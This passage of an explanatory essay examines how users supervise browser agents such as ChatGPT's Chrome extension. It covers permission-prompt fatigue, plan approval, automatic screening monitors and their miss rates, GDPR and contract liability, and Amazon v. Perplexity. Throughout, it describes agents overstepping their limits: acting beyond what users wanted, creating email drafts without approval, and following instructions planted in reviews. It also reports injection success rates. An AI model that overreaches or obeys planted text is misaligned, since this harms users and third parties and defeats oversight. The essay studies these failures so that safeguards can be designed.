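Before the tasks, 75.9% of participants said they often check an AI's work. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the gap between the reminder and the alert may not mean much. The study also measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they would have approved a particular step. Still, three quarters of the people whose work stopped for an alert reported nothing odd. The baker could likewise confirm an email prompted by a planted review.

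Users are poor judges of how closely they are paying attention. In interviews with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants could describe times when they had supervised an AI less closely, but they often hadn't noticed the lapse at the time. Yan's participants reported feeling in control under every system tested, including the one that blocked the least overreach. If ChatGPT users said in a survey that they felt in control, that would therefore be weak evidence that they were.

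There is good evidence that people don't read repeated questions from coding agents that ask dozens of times a session. This is less certain for the ChatGPT extension, because nobody has published how many questions a typical Work task produces, how often users accept them or how long they spend on each, though OpenAI presumably could.

### What the Health figure shows

OpenAI has published one related figure, for Health, a separate ChatGPT feature that uses medical and fitness information from sources the user connects. It said that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use this information when relevant without asking each time. OpenAI gave this as its reason when it announced, on 14 September 2026, that new Health connections would follow the user's general plugin setting. That setting is "Allow low-risk actions" by default, which lets ChatGPT use the data this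 way but still requires it to ask before a sensitive action, such as emailing a training plan to a running partner.

The figure could well reflect a real preference. Someone who connects her sleep records to ChatGPT presumably did so to ask about her sleep. A permission prompt before ChatGPT reads them adds little, and a sensible person might turn it off on the first day.

Fatigue could also explain this. Someone who has answered the same question fifteen times may choose the lasting option to stop being asked, as most participants in *Options, Not Clicks* said they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated clicks on "allow" shouldn't by themselves count as evidence that a user wants the system to decide for her in future. The Health users went further by choosing a lasting setting, but their reason is just as unclear.

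OpenAI probably has data that could help show whether people chose the lasting option out of preference or fatigue. Preference is more likely if most people chose it at the first question, and fatigue is more likely if they chose it after the tenth. OpenAI could also ask a sample of these people a month later what they had allowed.

Whatever the 70% wanted, their choice doesn't show what the other users, up to 30%, wanted. Under the new default, a new user who would prefer to be asked each time has to find the setting first. She took a clear step when she connected her records, but none to stop the questions, and under the GDPR's recitals, silence and pre-ticked boxes are not consent.

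The figure is even weaker evidence about Work in Chrome, because health users were deciding about information they had deliberately connected. A user who allows all sites lets ChatGPT access and act in accounts she may have forgotten she has.

### Comparing the remedies

When Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents, they found that users often had to choose between answering frequent questions and relying on an automatic reviewer they could neither inspect nor control. Designers have proposed several alternatives, but each has a drawback for the user.

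One approach is to ask fewer questions and time them better. ChatGPT would ask nothing while it reads and navigates, then stop before sending a message and show the baker the recipient, the text and whether she can undo the step. A system can also reuse an approval within narrow limits, such as "messages to the mill, but not to anyone new". The prototype in *Options, Not Clicks* handled 41.9% of the agent's tool requests this way. The baker gives up control over the steps in between, and an error within the limit, such as a badly worded email to the mill, goes through without her seeing it.

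Another remedy is to have the user approve a plan, as Anthropic does in the manual mode of its Chrome extension. A plan states the purpose of the access, which a site approval does not, so this remedy would bring ChatGPT's permissions closest to consent. People also seem to engage with plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, although they probably reject many of those plans because they want the job done differently, not because they are worried about safety.

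In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies. The agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that used plans, but participants were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action when it did appear. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a planning tool for coding agents, cites earlier research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust.

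Plans also make ChatGPT less flexible, because it has to write them before it has seen the supplier's website. If the order page has moved or the flour is out of stock, ChatGPT must either ask the baker to approve a new plan or depart from the one she approved. If it revises the plan too often, she will again have to answer frequent questions.

Automatic screening by a second model spares the user most of these permission prompts. In the experiment where people blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's screen blocked 89%. An earlier version did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

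Suppose ChatGPT takes 500 actions for the baker in a month, and five of them go beyond what she wanted. If every action needs her approval, she must answer 500 prompts. She would stop three of the five if she were as attentive as Yan's participants, and probably none or one if she were like Anthropic's testers. A screen with the error rates above would stop about four and wrongly block about two harmless actions. The rates come from coding at an AI company, so the comparison is rough, but it explains why a developer would prefer the screen.

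In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screen detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action. An employee might have said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the screen treated this as permission for overwriting the project's shared history. So a model that is good at spotting risky actions still has trouble judging consent, as anyone would, because the user's request was short and didn't mention the step.

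Screening can therefore make the baker safer while giving her less of a say. She may have consented to the screening, but she hasn't considered the actions it lets through. For example, Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even when set to "Needs approval", and they found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool. Protection also varies between products. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, planted instructions succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's auto-review in Codex, compared with 19.03% with full access. The test did not use OpenAI's Chrome extension.

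A filter that refers doubtful actions to the user still depends on her attention. In one group in Yan's study, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time.

The last remedy is to let the agent act, keep a log and make its actions easy to undo. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. The user gets a chance to object instead of being asked to agree in advance, which is reasonable for archiving an email or renaming a file but a poor safeguard for anything that leaves the account, such as the misdirected list of overdue invoices.

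Someone also has to read the logs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of a computer-use agent. When they had a long list of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. A baker with a tidy log might therefore spend less time checking it and feel surer of the result, but still not notice that the agent had the wrong Anna.

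## People and websites that have not agreed

The baker can agree only for herself, however well she understands what she allows. Her mailbox contains other people's information, such as the mill's prices and a customer's complaint about an allergic reaction to a walnut loaf. Work may write to people who think they are dealing with her and use websites whose owners have banned AI agents.

### People whose information is in the tabs

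The customer never agreed to let ChatGPT read her complaint. In Europe, the baker doesn't always need her consent, which is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data. A small business would more often rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the customer's interests and reasonable expectations. She expects the baker to read her email but may not expect an AI company to receive it. Because the complaint also reveals something about her health, the baker would need her explicit consent or one of a short list of exceptions, such as defending a legal claim.

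The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles that data on a controller's behalf. Who fills each role depends on the account and the purpose.

| Situation | Likely roles under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| The baker asks about her sister's holiday emails, on a personal plan | The baker is exempt; OpenAI is a controller |
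| She asks about customers' complaints, on a personal plan | The baker is a controller; so is OpenAI, for its own purposes |
| An employee asks about customers in the employer's Enterprise workspace | The employer is the controller; OpenAI is mainly its processor |
| An employee does the same on a personal plan, against the rules | Disputed; the employee may become a controller, and the employer still has to keep the data secure |

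The baker is exempt in the first case because the GDPR doesn't cover a person's "purely personal or household activity". The EU's Court of Justice interprets this exemption narrowly. In 2003 it refused the exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had described her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 it refused it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. The baker could therefore lose the exemption if Work posted her sister's news on a public site. Under its recitals, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, so OpenAI has duties to the sister even when the baker has none.

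The second case is awkward for small businesses that use individual plans. A company that buys a business plan can get a data processing agreement, in which OpenAI agrees to use the data on the company's instructions. A baker with a Plus subscription has no such agreement, and she passes her customers' data to OpenAI as a separate controller. OpenAI's early 2026 terms for individuals instead required users to promise that they had all the rights and permissions needed for whatever they entered. That promise protects OpenAI against the baker but does not help her customers.

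Regulators have started to address agents directly. In January 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a forward-looking report on agentic AI, which is not formal guidance. The office concluded that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agents they deploy. It warned that they might define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow open-ended tasks, and might give it more personal information than the task needs. Both warnings apply when a user approves a webmail site for a task involving one email, because the approval opens the whole mailbox. In April 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection regulators, published an expert's report on privacy risks in language models. That report also covers agents and treats responsibility as depending on how each service is set up.

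The customer does have rights against the baker, including the right to request a copy of her data or its deletion. To comply, the baker has to remember that ChatGPT read the complaint, because deleting the email does not remove its text from the ChatGPT conversation.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers patients. A dental practice must sign an agreement with any company that handles patient records for it. OpenAI offers such agreements for some business products but not for personal plans. A receptionist who opens the patient list in one tab and asks a personal ChatGPT account about another tab could therefore put the practice in breach, even if the agent clicks nothing.

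### People who receive what the agent sends

Few laws require the baker to tell Anna at the mill that software wrote a message. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It is unclear whether an email that ChatGPT sends from the baker's account counts as direct interaction with Anna. Since 2019, California has banned undisclosed bots, but only when someone uses them to mislead people about a sale or an election.

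Anna has little reason to care whether an agent wrote an order for twelve sacks. She needs to know that the baker takes responsibility for the order, as she would with a letter typed by a secretary. She has more reason to care if the message is an apology or a reference for a former employee, because she relies on the writer having thought about it. Telling her that an agent sends the baker's messages is also useful because she may then telephone to check when one asks for forty extra sacks or a new delivery address.

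Labeling every message would be excessive, since a user who has read and confirmed an email has adopted it as her own. Disclosure matters most when nobody has read the message before it is sent. OpenAI could add a disclosure line automatically in those cases, although the baker might then worry that customers would ignore her emails.

### Who is bound by an order or a form

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law in force in every US state except New York, covers contracts made by software. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing each step. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract.

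The Act's official commentary treats the program as a tool and generally holds its user responsible for the results. So if ChatGPT orders 400 sacks of flour when the baker wanted 40, the mill can argue that she has bought 400. If she had pressed "confirm" on a question that showed the number, the order would be her own act, and the mill would have little need to rely on section 14.

Section 10 of UETA also covers errors, but it fits this case badly. It lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake she made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent provided no way to prevent or correct it. She must also notify the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. Here ChatGPT made the mistake, not the baker. The mill's site also probably showed a summary page before the last click, which was a chance to correct the number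 even though ChatGPT clicked past it.

That leaves the ordinary law of mistake, under which the baker's position is much better if the mill knew or should have known that something was wrong. A bakery that buys 40 sacks every month and suddenly orders 400 has a reasonable argument, but one that orders 60 probably doesn't.

An order caused by a planted review is an even harder case. UETA attributes an electronic record to a person only if it was that person's act, so if a thief steals the baker's password and orders flour, the order isn't hers. The instruction in a planted review also comes from a stranger, but software she chose acted on it in a session she opened. No court appears to have decided such a case.

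The baker is unlikely to recover much from OpenAI. In its early-2026 terms for individuals, OpenAI told users to check output before relying on it and capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, that is $240. European consumers have statutory rights that such a clause can't remove. Business customers have separate contracts, though OpenAI excludes its usual warranties for features with the Elevated Risk label.

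Outsiders have sometimes had more success with claims against a company that uses AI than an AI developer's own customers might have against the developer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. If ChatGPT wrongly tells a baker's customers that a loaf contains no nuts, she should expect to be held responsible too.

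### Amazon v. Perplexity

Website operators have so far objected to browser agents mainly through one case, which concerns the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. The assistant can search and buy on Amazon through the user's logged-in account.

Amazon and Perplexity had argued about agents before. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had once used its own Amazon accounts on behalf of shoppers, which risked trouble with returns, and had agreed to stop using agents in the store unless the two companies reached terms. Amazon then noticed Comet's assistant in the store in August 2025. Perplexity declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

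Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California on 4 November. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports the central allegation, that Comet was disguised as Google Chrome while its agent entered private customer accounts. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on California's equivalent. It argued that once it had told Perplexity to stay out, Perplexity had no right to enter the accounts, even if the customer wanted it to. The complaint called this a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

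Perplexity replied that it was acting for the user and accused Amazon of bullying. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity also said Amazon sued to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, on 9 March 2026. Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws. The injunction barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that had kept using Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. The injunction never took effect because the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended it about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity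 AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

When the appeal judges heard arguments in June, one of them, Eric Tung, suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Stockopedia quotes Tung as adding that much of the case turned on finding the right analogy. On 4 August the court rejected that picture and cancelled the injunction. As Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains, its reasoning went roughly like this:

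1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or a company.
2. Comet's assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
3. To access a computer is to enter it. The user's browser requests pages from Amazon. Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots from the user's computer and send back instructions.
4. The user therefore accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help, and Perplexity does not.

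The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. They added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit kept its ruling narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and reports that it left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort. In a footnote, the court preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service.

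On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for the full court to rehear the case. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet reaches Amazon, because the August ruling depended on that.

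The dispute was back before the district court in early December 2026, and no later ruling appears to have been reported. The injunction does not bar Perplexity's assistant from shopping on Amazon, but no court has decided at trial whether it broke the law or a contract.

### What the ruling means for ChatGPT in Chrome

The extension resembles Comet in the respect that decided the appeal.

| | Comet's assistant | ChatGPT in the user's Chrome | ChatGPT's cloud browser |
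|---|---|---|---|
| Computer that contacts the website | The user's | The user's | OpenAI's |
| How the site can recognise the agent | Perplexity declined to identify it | No documented signature | A signature naming chatgpt.com |
| Who "accesses" the site, on the August reasoning | The user | Probably the user | Undecided |

When Work orders flour in the baker's own Chrome, her browser sends the request, and OpenAI's servers send the extension instructions on what to click. A court that followed the August ruling would probably conclude that she accessed the mill's site and OpenAI did not. It makes little difference that Comet is a whole browser and ChatGPT works through an extension. The Ninth Circuit compared Comet with the extension in an earlier case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*. That extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Comet's assistant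 did far more, and that still didn't count as accessing the site.

Two law firm articles, Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), point out that the result could change if an AI company's own servers connect to the site, as they do with the cloud browser. OpenAI would then be in a weaker legal position with the cloud browser, which identifies itself to websites, than with Work mode in the user's Chrome, which websites can't recognise. A developer concerned only with its own legal protection therefore has a reason to work inside the user's browser, where a planted instruction can also reach the most accounts.

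The ruling doesn't bind courts outside the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states. It also gives the user little protection. If the baker is the one who accesses Amazon's site, Amazon's complaint is with her. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking or other claims against users.

A contract claim is the more likely route for a website that objects. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves at all times and to stay away once Amazon asks them to, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*. An agent that works in a customer's Chrome without identifying itself would seem to break the first condition, and the customer has accepted those conditions. Such terms can be enforceable. LinkedIn lost to the data company hiQ on the meaning of the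 CFAA, but it later won $500,000 and a permanent injunction after the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ was collecting data on a large scale, so for an ordinary shopper a closed account is a bigger concern than a lawsuit.

On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, without going to court. It showed customers a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating its conditions of use. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Amazon could not rely on robots.txt, the file in which websites ask crawlers to stay off certain pages. Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that the file addresses crawlers by name and Muse gave none, so Amazon had to rely on its conditions of use.

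### May a site refuse a user's agent?

Some argue that a user's tool needs no further permission because people may already use similar tools without it. The baker can let Safari fill in her address at checkout, a comparison Perplexity itself made, and nobody thinks Apple has to ask the shop. If each site could choose which tools its visitors use, shops could also exclude tools that find lower prices. In a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, the Knight Institute argued that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage public-interest journalism and research that rely on automated tools (*Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026). Goldman adds that people would run legal risks in everyday browsing if they had to check each site's permission first.

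Amazon answers that an agent does much more than fill in an address. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, saying the apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The company complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

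Some of these complaints deserve more weight than others. A shop has good reasons to know when software is ordering. It may want to ask for a second confirmation of an order for 400 sacks, or investigate a run of strange purchases that might come from a planted instruction. The user shares that interest. Amazon's wish to keep showing people its own recommendations is a weaker reason to object, since customers have never had to look at them.

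Identification alone wouldn't end the dispute, because a site that can recognise agents can also refuse them all, which is presumably why Perplexity declined to identify its agent. A fair rule might require agents to identify themselves and let sites set conditions related to security, fraud or load, but not let them exclude an agent merely because it helps the customer compare prices. No American statute makes that distinction. OpenAI is also poorly placed to argue that sites can't restrict automated access, since its own terms forbid users from automatically extracting data from its services.

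The mill has probably never considered this. If its terms don't mention agents, the baker has a good case that her permission to use the account covers using it through ordinary software. She can also ask Anna, an option that a shopper on Amazon doesn't have.
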